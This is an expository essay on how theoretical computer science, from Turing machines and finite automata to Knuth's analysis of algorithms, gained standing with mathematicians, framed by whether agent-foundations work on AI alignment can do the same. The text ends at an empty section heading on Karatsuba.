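# How theoretical computer science won computing a place in mathematics, and whether agent foundations can do the same for AI alignment

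## Where computing stood with mathematicians in the 1960s

Theoretical computer science is the study of computation through definitions and proofs. Researchers define abstract machines and work out what they can do, count the steps an algorithm takes, and ask how much time or memory a problem needs under any algorithm. The field's central open question, P versus NP, is roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It is among the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. In the 1960s computing had machines, programs and a great many students, but few theorems, and many mathematicians did not take it seriously. Since 2013 some researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have similarly tried to win academic standing by posing their problems as mathematics.

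### Forsythe's talk in Toronto

George Forsythe (1967) described the new field to mathematicians in *What to Do Till the Computer Scientist Comes*. Forsythe was a numerical analyst, a specialist in getting accurate numbers out of computers, and had founded Stanford's computer science department. He spoke on a Mathematical Association of America panel in Toronto on 30 August 1967. Computing, he said, had many programming systems, languages and techniques for getting round particular difficulties, but was "poor in theorems and general theories". In his account, it shared its deep questions with logic, economics, applied physics and mathematics, and most of what computer scientists knew was design technique.

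He thought technique always comes before theory, and compared computing with early engineering and with mathematical analysis in the time after Newton. Computers were changing drastically every three or four years, which left hardly any chance to build a theory, but he expected this stage to pass. In the meantime he asked mathematicians to welcome the computer scientist on campus, adding "please don't judge him as a mathematician, for he isn't one". He also flattered them a little, saying that computer science was not yet very deep and mathematicians were very smart, so a bit of background reading should not be onerous.

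Theory had little place in his own department at Stanford. He reported that about half of its graduate students in computer science worked on programming languages and systems, about 40 percent on artificial intelligence, and about 10 percent on numerical mathematics. He did not list the theory of computation as an area.

Forsythe also offered his listeners some research problems, which he said would help both computer science and their own publication lists. One was how to make a computer simplify an algebraic expression, which first requires a definition of "simpler". Another was how to analyse parallel computers, which were about to arrive. The most important in hindsight, to which he gave only a few lines, was how much storage a program and its data would take and how long the algorithm would run. He called this "the complexity of solvability". Logicians had shown that some problems have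 an algorithm and others have none, but Forsythe said that knowing a problem is solvable is only the beginning. He mentioned some results by the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others, and said that much more research was needed.

Forsythe's talk gives only one department head's view of what mathematicians thought. He favoured separate departments for computing, and he said he was stressing the differences between the fields because this audience might not know of them. He held the same view three years later. *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science*, Donald Knuth's 1972 tribute, quotes a memo of April 1970 in which Forsythe found "very little evidence" that mathematicians were taking any interest in the mathematical theory of computation, by which he meant questions of speed, optimality, data structures, storage and proofs that programs are correct. If mathematicians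 did become interested, he thought, the hard core of computer science might merge into discrete mathematics (the mathematics of separate objects such as whole numbers and networks). If they did not, computer scientists might absorb discrete mathematics themselves.

A few mathematicians had been keen on computers from the start. *Doing Mathematics on the ENIAC* (De Mol, 2009) describes how the number theorist Derrick Lehmer and the mathematician John von Neumann used the ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, in the 1940s. Lehmer had been building his own machines for searching through the whole numbers since 1926, the first out of bicycle chains. But he wanted a tool for number theory, which is different from wanting to prove theorems about computation itself. Forsythe found this second interest lacking in his mathematician colleagues.

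### The theory that already existed

By the 1960s, the best theorems about computation were about thirty years old, older than the electronic computer. Alan Turing (1936) described an imaginary machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* to define exactly which numbers a person could calculate by following rules. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each holding at most one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

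Turing's first example of a machine has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right. In the second it only moves right. In the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and goes back to the first. The digits end up on alternate squares because Turing kept the squares in between for rough notes.

Because the table of rules is finite, one can write it as a single whole number. (The number for the machine just described begins 31332531.) One machine can then take another's description as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine on its tape and prints the same sequence that machine would print. He also used it to prove that no algorithm can answer some questions, such as whether the machine with a given number will keep printing digits forever.

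Suppose a machine D could always answer that question correctly. Then we could build a machine H that runs through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and uses D to pick out the machines that never stall. H prints the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never stalls either, because D always answers and every machine on the list eventually produces the digit H needs. So H is also on the list, say in hundredth place. When H gets there, it has to find its own hundredth digit by simulating itself from the beginning. The simulated H prints 99 digits, reaches the hundredth place, and has to start simulating itself in turn, without end, so H never prints its hundredth digit. This means H stalls, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it never does, so D cannot exist.

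A yes-or-no question of this sort, which no algorithm answers correctly in every case, is called "undecidable". Turing went on to show that the problem in his title is also undecidable. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical process to decide whether any given formula of first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists", is provable. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion as Turing a few months earlier.

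Church reached the same result with a definition of "computable" that looks nothing like Turing's. He used functions whose values can be obtained by repeatedly substituting symbols, which he called lambda-definable. Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand had a third definition, the recursive functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts, Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda-definable and the recursive functions are the same, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions. Later definitions by Emil Post, Andrei Markov and others gave the same class. Gödel had thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and seems to have been persuaded only when he saw Turing's. In 1946 he said that computability was the first interesting notion about knowledge to be given an "absolute" definition, one that does not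 depend on the formalism.

This agreement is strong evidence, though not proof, that Turing and the others had captured the ordinary idea of following a procedure. That idea is informal, so mathematicians would have to replace it with something exact before they could prove anything about it. Post complained at the time that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition, and that this would blind people to the need to keep checking it.

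This mathematics was good, but it did little for computing's reputation, mostly because it belonged to logic. Quanta Magazine's *Does Computer Science Need Computers?* (2026) points out that Turing modelled a person calculating to settle a question about the foundations of mathematics, not to understand future computers. Forsythe told his audience that questions of theoretical computability, "however fundamental", stayed in the background of computer science, where the central questions were economic ones about speed, accuracy and cost.

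Engineers used one other piece of existing mathematics, Boolean algebra, to design circuits. It works with two values, 1 and 0, and the operations "and", "or" and "not". Two switches in series pass a current only if both are closed, which is "and"; two switches in parallel pass it if either is closed, which is "or". An engineer can therefore write a circuit as a formula and save parts by finding a shorter equivalent formula. In *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature*, the historian Michael Mahoney quotes the algebraist Garrett Birkhoff on how mathematicians saw this. Birkhoff had spent thirty years generalising Boolean algebra, and all that time he regarded the finite cases as trivial because he could describe every one of them. Engineers raised the problem of finding the shortest formula, which he had completely ignored. The problem turned out to be simple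 to state and extremely hard to solve.

According to Mahoney, logic and the Boolean algebra of circuits were the only fields of mathematics that dealt with the computer in the late 1940s. Logicians could prove that certain things were beyond any machine, and circuit designers could work out how to add two digits. Mathematics offered no basis for a theory of everything in between, which includes nearly all actual computing.

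### Von Neumann's complaint

In 1948 von Neumann wanted a theory of automata, by which he meant information-processing machines in general, but he thought the available mathematics was poorly suited to it. Formal logic deals in all-or-none concepts and has very little contact with the real and complex numbers. This leaves it, in the words that Mahoney quotes, "cut off from the best cultivated portions of mathematics". Von Neumann was referring to analysis, the theory of limits and continuous functions that grew out of the calculus. Logicians had to work instead in combinatorics, which he called the most difficult part of mathematics. A theory of digital machines seemed to be a part of formal logic, so it would probably have the same trouble.

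This technical complaint also bears on computing's standing with mathematicians. If a new field's theorems don't use analysis, the many mathematicians who know analysis have no particular way into the field.

Von Neumann went on to predict that the theory would become less combinatorial. Mahoney ends the quotation before that prediction and takes him to have suspected that the theory would be combinatorial. Logicians, von Neumann said, ask only whether one can reach a result in a finite number of steps, even if those steps would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Someone building a machine has to care about the number of steps, because the machine must finish on time and every step carries a small chance of failure. A fast computer might perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations on a typical problem, so the chance of an error in any one operation has to be small compared with one in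 10<sup>12</sup>. Von Neumann expected a logic that counted steps and tolerated occasional errors to move towards analysis and end up near thermodynamics.

Von Neumann was wrong about analysis, at least for the next two decades, when the theory that emerged came from algebra and combinatorics. But he was right that steps should be counted, and very early, since Forsythe was still asking for more or less the same thing nineteen years later. Charles Babbage had raised the question in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that his planned calculating engine would make people ask which course of calculation gives a result in the shortest time. Quanta Magazine suggests that progress was delayed because the question does not look deep until one starts on it, and it did not seem worth starting on until researchers had real computers to play with.

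### How to tell whether mathematicians accept a field

A field has mathematical standing when mathematicians accept its problems and results as worth their attention. This acceptance can't be measured directly, but there is public evidence of it. Mathematics journals publish papers on the subject, and it has its own heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, which indexes and summarises new work in mathematics. The organisers of the International Congress of Mathematicians, normally held every four years, invite people to lecture on it. There are prizes and posts in mathematics departments for work in the field, and its problems appear on mathematicians' lists of important unsolved problems. Mathematicians in other areas start to use its theorems in their own proofs.

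I would not be safe to count these signs equally, because they are not equally hard to get.

A heading in *Mathematical Reviews* mostly shows that there are enough papers to need one. A prize or an invited lecture depends on the taste of a small committee. Use in somebody else's proof is the least likely to result from fashion or goodwill, since the person who borrows a theorem needs it for the proof. These signs of acceptance can also conflict with other evidence. Theoretical computer science had its own heading by 1970, the year of Forsythe's gloomy memo.

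Mahoney writes that at the heart of a discipline is an agenda, a shared sense of which questions need answers, which matter most, and where the answers will lead. Newcomers learn the agenda and gain standing by solving problems that others already think important, and eventually by adding good problems of their own. Turing's paper fits this account because it answered the decision problem, which Hilbert had already told mathematicians was important.

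Mahoney is writing about standing within a discipline. Computing in the 1960s had a harder problem, because it needed standing with mathematicians, and its questions, such as how much storage a program needs, were not on their agenda. Computer scientists could try to solve a problem mathematicians already wanted solved, or they could state a question of their own so precisely that mathematicians came to want the answer.

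Some alignment researchers have attempted something similar with agent foundations, which is the search for mathematical definitions and theorems about reasoning, decision and goals in idealised agents, for the sake of alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began the programme, and in 2013 it openly adopted the strategy of posing alignment problems as mathematics. Whether that can work depends partly on why mathematicians came to accept computing. They may have done so because computer scientists had finally stated their problems precisely, or only because the theorems settled questions mathematicians already cared about. It also matters what computer scientists had to leave out of their questions to make them precise enough to prove things about. Similar omissions could be a serious problem for alignment, since a theorem about an idealised agent might impress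 mathematicians without making any actual AI system safer.

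## Finite automata and formal languages become algebra

Between 1951 and the mid-1960s, the theory of finite automata developed in the gap between logic and circuit design that von Neumann had wanted to fill. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string of symbols from left to right, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. Some of its states are accepting states, and it accepts a string if it is in one of them when the string ends. A language is any set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

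Combination locks and cash registers fit this description well. The logician John Myhill used both as examples in lecture notes from 1957, and admitted that digital computers and dial telephones fit it less well. Salomaa quotes the notes in *Myhill, Church and Others* (2010).

### Nerve nets and circuits

The first main theorem came from a model of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of idealised neurons that fire or stay quiet at each tick of a clock. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory ones, fired one tick earlier. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which patterns of past input such a net can detect by firing one chosen neuron. He did the work for RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. He found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of nets with loops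 obscure, so he started again on his own.

Kleene first looked at patterns that occupy a fixed number of ticks, which are easy to detect but make a poor model of memory. In his example, Solomon Grundy burns his hand on the stove on Monday. He needs one net to avoid the stove on Tuesday, a partly different net on Wednesday, and so on. If Grundy lived longer than his nets allowed for, he would forget one day from the start of his life for each extra day he lived. Kleene therefore assumed the machine would run forever and allowed patterns of any length.

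He built these longer patterns from the fixed ones with three operations: allowing either of two patterns, putting one directly after the other, and repeating one any number of times in a row. Theorists now write repetition with a star, so (ab)* stands for ab repeated zero or more times. Kleene proved that finite automata can detect all the patterns built this way, and no others. He called these patterns "regular events" and asked readers to suggest a more descriptive term, but no suggestion caught on.

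A revised version appeared in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, which the annotated reading list *Computation, Automata, Languages* (2001) describes as a collection of ways computer science could have gone. The same volume contained a paper by Edward Moore on sequential machines, the engineers' name for circuits whose output depends on a stored state as well as the present input. Moore asked how much an experimenter could learn about such a machine's states by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. Engineers had a practical interest in the subject. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits David Huffman with a method, published in 1954, for deriving efficient circuits from a description of the states. Kleene and Moore were writing about essentially the same object, but Mahoney notes that neither took any account of the other.

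### Rabin and Scott's subset construction

Two young logicians, Michael Rabin and Dana Scott, combined the two lines of work at IBM in the summer of 1957. *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (Rabin and Scott, 1959) argued that the Turing machine was unrealistic because in general nobody can predict how much tape it will need. The paper also replaced the engineers' complicated outputs with a simple yes or no.

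Some questions that are undecidable for Turing machines are easy in principle for finite automata, such as whether a machine accepts any string at all. Suppose an automaton has r states and accepts a string of r or more symbols. It must pass through some state twice while reading it. Cutting out the symbols between the two visits leaves a shorter string that it also accepts. So if the automaton accepts anything, it accepts a string of fewer than r symbols, and one can try all of those.

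Rabin and Scott then defined nondeterministic automata, in which the table may list several next states, or none, for the same state and input symbol. The machine accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. No probabilities are involved. The definition of NP uses Turing machines with the same freedom.

A nondeterministic automaton needs four states, numbered 0 to 3, to recognize the strings of 0s and 1s whose third symbol from the end is 1. It starts in state 0 and can stay there on either symbol, but on a 1 it may move to state 1 instead. Any symbol then takes it from state 1 to state 2, and any further symbol takes it to state 3, which is accepting and has no outgoing transitions. Some run on a string therefore ends in state 3 exactly when the string's third symbol from the end is 1.

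The subset construction turns this into an ordinary automaton. Each state of the new machine is a set of old states. The new machine starts in the set of old starting states, here {0}. On each symbol, it moves to the set of all states the old machine could enter from any member of the current set. It accepts if the set it ends in contains an old accepting state. On the string 101, it goes from {0} to {0, 1}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 1, 3}, and accepts because this set contains 3. If another 0 follows, it moves to {0, 2} and correctly rejects, since the third symbol from the end of 1010 is 0. At every step the set contains exactly the states the old machine could be in, so the two machines accept the same strings.

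Choice therefore adds nothing to what finite automata can recognise, but removing it can greatly increase the number of states. A machine with k states has 2<sup>k</sup> sets of states. For the language "the nth symbol from the end is 1", the nondeterministic automaton has n+1 states. State 0 belongs to every reachable set, and the other n states occur in every combination, so the new machine has 2<sup>n</sup> states.

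No deterministic automaton can do this with fewer states. Two different strings of length n differ at some position i. Adding the same i−1 symbols to the end of both makes that position the nth from the end, so the automaton must accept one and reject the other. It can do that only if the two original strings left it in different states. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of length n, so it needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> states. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 states, against 21 for the nondeterministic automaton.

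This argument works for any language. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever string is added to the end of both, the results are either both in the language or both outside it. Rabin and Scott, simplifying a theorem of Anil Nerode's, showed that a language is regular exactly when its strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the number of classes is the smallest number of states an automaton needs to recognize the language. The definition of the classes does not mention a machine, which made regular languages look much more like ordinary mathematical objects.

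### From a three-state machine to a group

The French mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger took the algebra much further than Kleene or Rabin and Scott had, and a small example shows how.

An automaton that accepts the binary numbers divisible by 3 needs three states, one for each of the remainders 0, 1 and 2. It starts at 0, which is also the only accepting state. Appending a 0 to a binary number doubles it, so reading 0 sends remainder r to 2r modulo 3. Appending a 1 doubles the number and adds one, so reading 1 sends r to 2r+1 modulo 3. On 1001, which is nine, the automaton goes from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0, so it accepts.

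Schützenberger's approach is to look at what a string does to all the states at once. Reading 0 leaves remainder 0 alone and swaps 1 and 2. Reading 1 swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 alone. A longer string performs these swaps one after another, reading from the left:

| String | Remainder 0 goes to | Remainder 1 goes to | Remainder 2 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
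| 01 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These are all six ways of rearranging three things, so longer strings can't produce any new rearrangements. Together they form S3, the symmetric group on three objects, which most mathematics students meet in their first algebra course.

Every finite automaton has a collection of maps like this. Any two of the maps can be combined, and the empty string gives a map that changes nothing, so the collection is a monoid, which is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses. If the automaton has as few states as possible, as this one does, the monoid depends only on the language and is called the language's syntactic monoid.

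Schützenberger used the monoid to determine which languages can be built without Kleene's star. These star-free languages are built from finite languages by union, complement (taking all the strings not in a language) and joining strings end to end. *Mathematical Foundations of Automata Theory* (Pin, 2025) gives the example of (ab)*, which is star-free even though this expression for it uses a star. It consists of the strings of a's and b's that do not begin with b, do not end with a, and never contain aa or bb, and those conditions can be written without a star. The language (aa)*, which consists of the strings with an even number of a's and no other letters, is not star-free.

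Schützenberger's theorem of 1965 reduces the question of whether a regular language needs a star to a finite calculation. Trying expressions one by one could never prove that a star is necessary, because there are infinitely many. The theorem states that a regular language is star-free exactly when its syntactic monoid is aperiodic, which means that for every element x, the powers x, x<sup>2</sup>, x<sup>3</sup>, ... eventually stop changing. For (ab)*, the powers of every element stop changing by x<sup>2</sup>, but for (aa)*, reading a swaps two states, so the powers of a alternate for ever.

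The multiples of 3 fail this test too. Reading 0 repeatedly swaps remainders 1 and 2, and reading 01 repeatedly moves all three remainders round in a cycle. A finite monoid is aperiodic only if every group inside it has one element, and this whole monoid is a group with six elements. So every expression for the binary multiples of 3 must use the star. Robert McNaughton later showed that the star-free languages are exactly those that first-order logic can define by statements about which symbols come before which, so no such statement defines the multiples of 3.

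Pin ranks Schützenberger's theorem second only to Kleene's in this part of the subject. The theorem also led to a harder question about how deeply stars must be nested if complements are allowed. According to *Star-Free Languages and Local Divisors*, it is unknown whether one level is enough for every regular language. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a bound of three levels, which appears in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

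### Grammars, stacks and Algol

Linguistics supplied another way to describe the same languages. At a 1956 symposium at MIT, Schützenberger spoke on the algebra of codes, and the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke on mathematical models of grammar. For Chomsky, a grammar is a list of rules for replacing symbols. For example, a grammar might have the two rules "replace S with aSa" and "replace S with b". Starting from S, one can get aSa, then aaSaa, then aabaa. This grammar generates every string that has a single b with the same number of a's on each side.

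No finite automaton accepts exactly these strings. Because it has finitely many states, an automaton must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's, say five and eight. It then processes the rest of the string the same way in both cases, so if it accepts five a's followed by a b and five more a's, it also accepts eight a's followed by a b and five more a's, which it should reject. Rabin and Scott gave this example with 0 and 1 in place of a and b.

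Adding a stack fixes this. It is a store from which the machine can take only the item it added most recently. The machine puts one item on the stack for each a before the b, takes one off for each a after it, and accepts the string if the stack runs out exactly when the string does. A finite automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. The stack came from work on machine translation and on translating formulas into machine code.

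The example grammar is context-free, because each rule replaces a single symbol whatever its neighbours are. Chomsky showed in 1962 that context-free grammars generate exactly the languages that nondeterministic pushdown automata accept. This was one level of a general match between four kinds of grammar and four kinds of machine:

| Grammar | Matching machine | Example of a language at this level |
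|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Binary multiples of 3 |
| Context-free | Nondeterministic pushdown automaton | Some a's, a b, then the same number of a's |
| Context-sensitive | Nondeterministic Turing machine with tape only in proportion to the input | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order |
| Unrestricted | Turing machine | Descriptions of Turing machines that eventually stop |

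Each level contains the ones above it in the table, and each example is beyond the machines on the previous row.

Schützenberger also gave the context-free level an algebraic form. When a language is written as a formal sum of its strings, the example grammar becomes the equation S = aSa + b. Its solution is the infinite series b + aba + aabaa + …, in which the order of the letters matters. He had already divided such series into "rational" and "algebraic" ones, by analogy with ordinary power series. The rational series corresponded to finite automata. Mahoney writes that Schützenberger could not at first name any language or machine for the algebraic series. In 1961 he found that they corresponded to Chomsky's context-free languages.

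Programmers, meanwhile, had invented context-free grammars independently. The report that defined the programming language Algol 60 gave the language's syntax in a new notation, the Backus-Naur form. In 1962 Seymour Ginsburg and Gordon Rice showed that the rules for portions of Algol formed a context-free grammar. They read the rules as equations between sets of strings. In the equation S = aSa + b, substituting the empty set for S on the right gives {b}, substituting {b} gives {b, aba}, and so on. Each set contains the one before it, and their union is the smallest set that satisfies the equation, which is the language. Ginsburg and Rice could rely on a theorem by Alfred Tarski about lattices, which are ordered systems in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

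This soon proved useful in practice. Edward Irons, a graduate student at Yale, tried building compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, directly from the Algol notation. According to the National Research Council, building a compiler had once needed a large team but became something a teacher could set as homework.

### Which mathematicians took it up

Logicians were the first mathematicians to take up finite automata. Nerode published his theorem in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* in 1958. Four years later, Alonzo Church gave an invited one-hour lecture on logic and finite automata at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Stockholm. Salomaa, who was there, remembers an audience of perhaps more than a thousand. The invitation probably owed a good deal to Church's fame, but he wanted to use automata to get new results in logic,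 as other logicians were already doing.

In the early 1960s Richard Büchi showed how to decide statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, in a language with "next number" but no addition, by using automata that read infinite strings. Rabin extended this in 1969 to the infinite binary tree, in which every node has two children. He proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about the tree written using "left child", "right child", and "for all" or "there exists" applied to nodes and to sets of nodes.

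He translated each statement into an automaton that runs down a labelled tree. "Or" becomes a union of two languages, and "there exists a set" becomes a nondeterministic choice of labels. "Not" requires an automaton for the complement, which is the difficult step. Deciding whether the statement is true then means checking whether the automaton accepts any tree, a problem Rabin and Scott had already solved for finite strings. Logicians could then settle other decision problems by translating them into statements about the tree, including one about all countable linear orderings. Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide first-order logic in general, so logicians valued a positive answer for a language this expressive.

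Algebraists took longer. *Mathematical Reviews* gave theoretical computer science a main heading at about the time Garrett Birkhoff announced his own change of mind. Birkhoff studied lattices, and his father, also a mathematician, had once asked him what use they could be. By 1970 Birkhoff had written a textbook of applied algebra with Thomas Bartee, partly for people who used digital computers. In an article from the same period, which Mahoney quotes, he compared the problems of computing with the Greek ruler-and-compass problems, such as trisecting an angle. The Greek problems had little technological importance but profoundly influenced number theory, and he expected optimisation and computational complexity to deepen algebra similarly.

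All this is hard to reconcile with Forsythe's complaint in 1970 that mathematicians took little interest. This may partly be because he was thinking of questions such as speed and storage. Apart from Birkhoff's remarks on optimisation, most of the interest was in the logic and algebra of automata, which had by then moved some way from those questions.

Samuel Eilenberg went furthest in making automata theory part of algebra. He was a founder of category theory and a member of Bourbaki, the group that set out to rebuild mathematics on axioms. In 1974 he published the first volume of *Automata, Languages, and Machines*, arguing that the subject had "many deep results which merit becoming part of mathematics", whatever their origin. He disliked the name "automata theory", and used to tell Salomaa that nobody says "groups theory". Schützenberger's theorem had matched the star-free languages with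 one class of monoids. Eilenberg proved a general theorem of this form, showing that certain families of regular languages correspond one to one with the families of finite monoids that are closed under a few standard algebraic operations.

Eilenberg hoped that some of this would become a standard part of algebra, but this has only partly happened. Half a century later, Pin still devotes a large part of his notes to the theory of semigroups (monoids that may lack an identity), because mathematics and computer science students don't usually learn it.

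Better evidence of acceptance came from geometry in the 1980s. The elements of many infinite groups can be written as words in a few generators, and the word problem asks whether two words stand for the same element. No algorithm solves it for every group that has a finite description. James Cannon, David Epstein, William Thurston and others used finite automata to solve it for a class of groups called "automatic". For each of these groups, one automaton accepts at least one word for each element, and others read two accepted words side by side and check whether they stand for the same element or for elements one generator apart. The word problem can then be solved in time at most proportional to the square of the words' length. Automatic groups include the hyperbolic groups, which are very important in geometry. Thurston had already won a Fields Medal for his work on three-dimensional spaces,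 and he and his colleagues used automata to understand the groups that interested them.

### McCarthy's objection

Some computer scientists, including John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, were less impressed. In his 1962 conference talk *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (reissued 1996), McCarthy said he wanted to prove that programs meet their specifications, and hoped that computer-checked proofs could almost eliminate debugging. This would require theorists to study how computers represent data in memory and how programs represent procedures. From this point of view, he said, most current work on automata was "beside the point".

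McCarthy agreed that a computer is a finite automaton. He objected that the theorems used finiteness to show that a machine must eventually repeat a state, and that anyone who waited for an IBM 7090 to do so for that reason alone was "in for a very long wait". The 7090's main memory held 32,768 words of 36 bits, so it had more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. Rabin and Scott had chosen finite machines because they seemed more realistic than Turing's, and had said that the number of states did not matter in theory. But with that many states, their test for whether a machine accepts anything would never finish in practice.

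The theory still works for small parts of a computer system when they have few enough states. The National Research Council lists compilers, text search and communication protocols among the uses of state machines. But McCarthy was right about the theorems he wanted. A context-free grammar can help determine whether an Algol program is properly formed, but not whether the program computes the right answer.

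Rabin worried that the subject would lose its connection to machines. In a 1964 lecture he advised that any generalisation of the finite automaton "ought to be based on some intuitive notion of machines", because intuition about how machines behave would help people guess and prove theorems. Mahoney describes two later traditions, the algebra of Eilenberg's treatise and the more practical textbooks of Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman, and puts the textbooks on Rabin's side. But Eilenberg's algebra stayed connected to computation too, since he had no interest in an existence theorem unless it came with an algorithm for producing the thing in question.

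## Knuth and the analysis of algorithms

Forsythe had asked mathematicians to look into how long a program runs and how much storage it needs, but most of the algebra that grew out of finite automata had little to do with these questions. Donald Knuth built a subject out of them, the analysis of algorithms, which involves calculating how many steps an algorithm takes, exactly or approximately for large inputs. He could present it to mathematicians as a fellow mathematician, since his 1963 doctoral thesis was about finite projective planes. He joined Forsythe's department at Stanford in 1968.

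Knuth was slow to connect mathematics and programming. In *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science*, Knuth (1980) recalled that he took up higher mathematics and programming in 1957, and for four years was a mathematician in one building and a programmer in another. In the summer of 1962 he spent a day or two analysing hashing with linear probing, a way of storing records in a table. The program calculates a slot for each record from its contents, and if that slot is full it tries the next ones in order until it finds an empty one. When a large table is a fraction α full, the program must look at about ½(1 + 1/(1−α)) slots on average to find a stored record, which is 5.5 slots for a table that is 90 percent full. At the time Knuth thought this analysis was merely combinatorics applied to a programming problem.

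### What to count

An analyst first picks an operation to count, such as comparing two items or multiplying two digits. Different machines do these at different speeds, so the analyst often ignores constant factors and uses big-O notation, which number theorists introduced in the 1890s and Knuth popularised in computing. A function f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants C and N such that |f(n)| is at most C × g(n) for every n ≥ N. For example, 3n<sup>2</sup> + 50n is O(n<sup>2</sup>), because it is at most 4n<sup>2</sup> once n reaches 50. Big-O gives only an upper bound, so the same function is also O(n<sup>3</sup>). In 1976 Knuth proposed that computer scientists write Ω for a lower bound and Θ when the same function gives both bounds.

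An algorithm can take very different numbers of steps on two inputs of the same length. Its worst case is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given length. Its average case is the mean over all inputs of that length, which requires an assumption about how likely each input is. Both measures describe a single algorithm. Finding the fewest steps in which any algorithm could solve a problem is usually much harder, because the proof has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

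### Quicksort

In about 1960, as a visiting student in Moscow, Tony Hoare invented quicksort, a method for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go to the left of the pivot and larger ones to the right. Quicksort then repeats this on each side until no side has more than one item.

Let C<sub>n</sub> be the average number of comparisons for n different items, if every starting order is equally likely. Comparing the pivot with the others takes n−1 comparisons. The pivot is equally likely to be the smallest item, the second smallest, and so on. If it is the kth smallest, it leaves k−1 items on the left and n−k on the right, and each side is still in random order. Therefore

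C<sub>n</sub> = n − 1 + (1/n) × [the sum of C<sub>k−1</sub> + C<sub>n−k</sub> for k from 1 to n], with C<sub>0</sub> = 0.

Each of C<sub>0</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>n−1</sub> occurs twice in that sum. Multiplying by n gives

nC<sub>n</sub> = n(n−1) + 2(C<sub>0</sub> + C<sub>1</sub> + … + C<sub>n−1</sub>).

Now write down the same equation for n−1 and subtract it. Nearly all of the long sum cancels, which leaves

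nC<sub>n</sub> = (n+1)C<sub>n−1</sub> + 2(n−1).

Dividing by n(n+1), and splitting the last fraction in two, gives

C<sub>n</sub>/(n+1) = C<sub>n−1</sub>/n + 4/(n+1) − 2/n.

The left side and the first term on the right now have the same form, so we can apply the equation again and again until we reach C<sub>0</sub>. This shows that C<sub>n</sub>/(n+1) is the sum of 4/(k+1) − 2/k for k from 1 to n. The nth harmonic number, H<sub>n</sub>, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In terms of H<sub>n</sub>, the sum is 2H<sub>n</sub> − 4n/(n+1), and multiplying by n+1 gives the answer:

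C<sub>n</sub> = 2(n+1)H<sub>n</sub> − 4n.

For two items the formula gives 2 × 3 × 3/2 − 8 = 1, which is right, since one comparison sorts them. For three items it gives 2 × 4 × 11/6 − 12 = 8/3, which we can also check by hand. Comparing the pivot with the other two items takes two comparisons. If the pivot is the middle item, which happens a third of the time, the list is then in order. Otherwise the other two items are on the same side of the pivot and need one more comparison. The average is therefore (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 8/3.

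H<sub>n</sub> is close to ln n + 0.577, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the average grows like 2n ln n and is O(n log n). The worst case is much slower. If the pivot is always the smallest or largest item left, quicksort makes (n−1) + (n−2) + … + 1 = n(n−1)/2 comparisons. A version that always takes the first item as its pivot makes this many comparisons when the list is already in order.

No sorting method can beat n log n if its only information about the order comes from comparing items. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2<sup>k</sup> different sequences of results. There are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 possible starting orders, and each must produce a different sequence. So 2<sup>k</sup> must be at least n!, and k must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(n!). This limit applies to the average as well as the worst case.

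| Items | log<sub>2</sub>(n!), the limit for any comparison sort | Quicksort, average | Quicksort, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.58 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 8,529 | 10,986 | 499,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 million | 24.8 million | 500 billion |

For large lists, quicksort's average is at most about 39 percent above the limit. The limit is not always attainable. For 12 items it is 29 comparisons in the worst case, but Mark Wells showed by a computer search in 1965 that every method sometimes needs at least 30. The proof also assumes that a method sorts only by comparing items, so the theorem does not apply to punched-card machines, which sorted numbers one digit at a time without comparing any two of them.

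### Karatsuba and the multiplication of numbers

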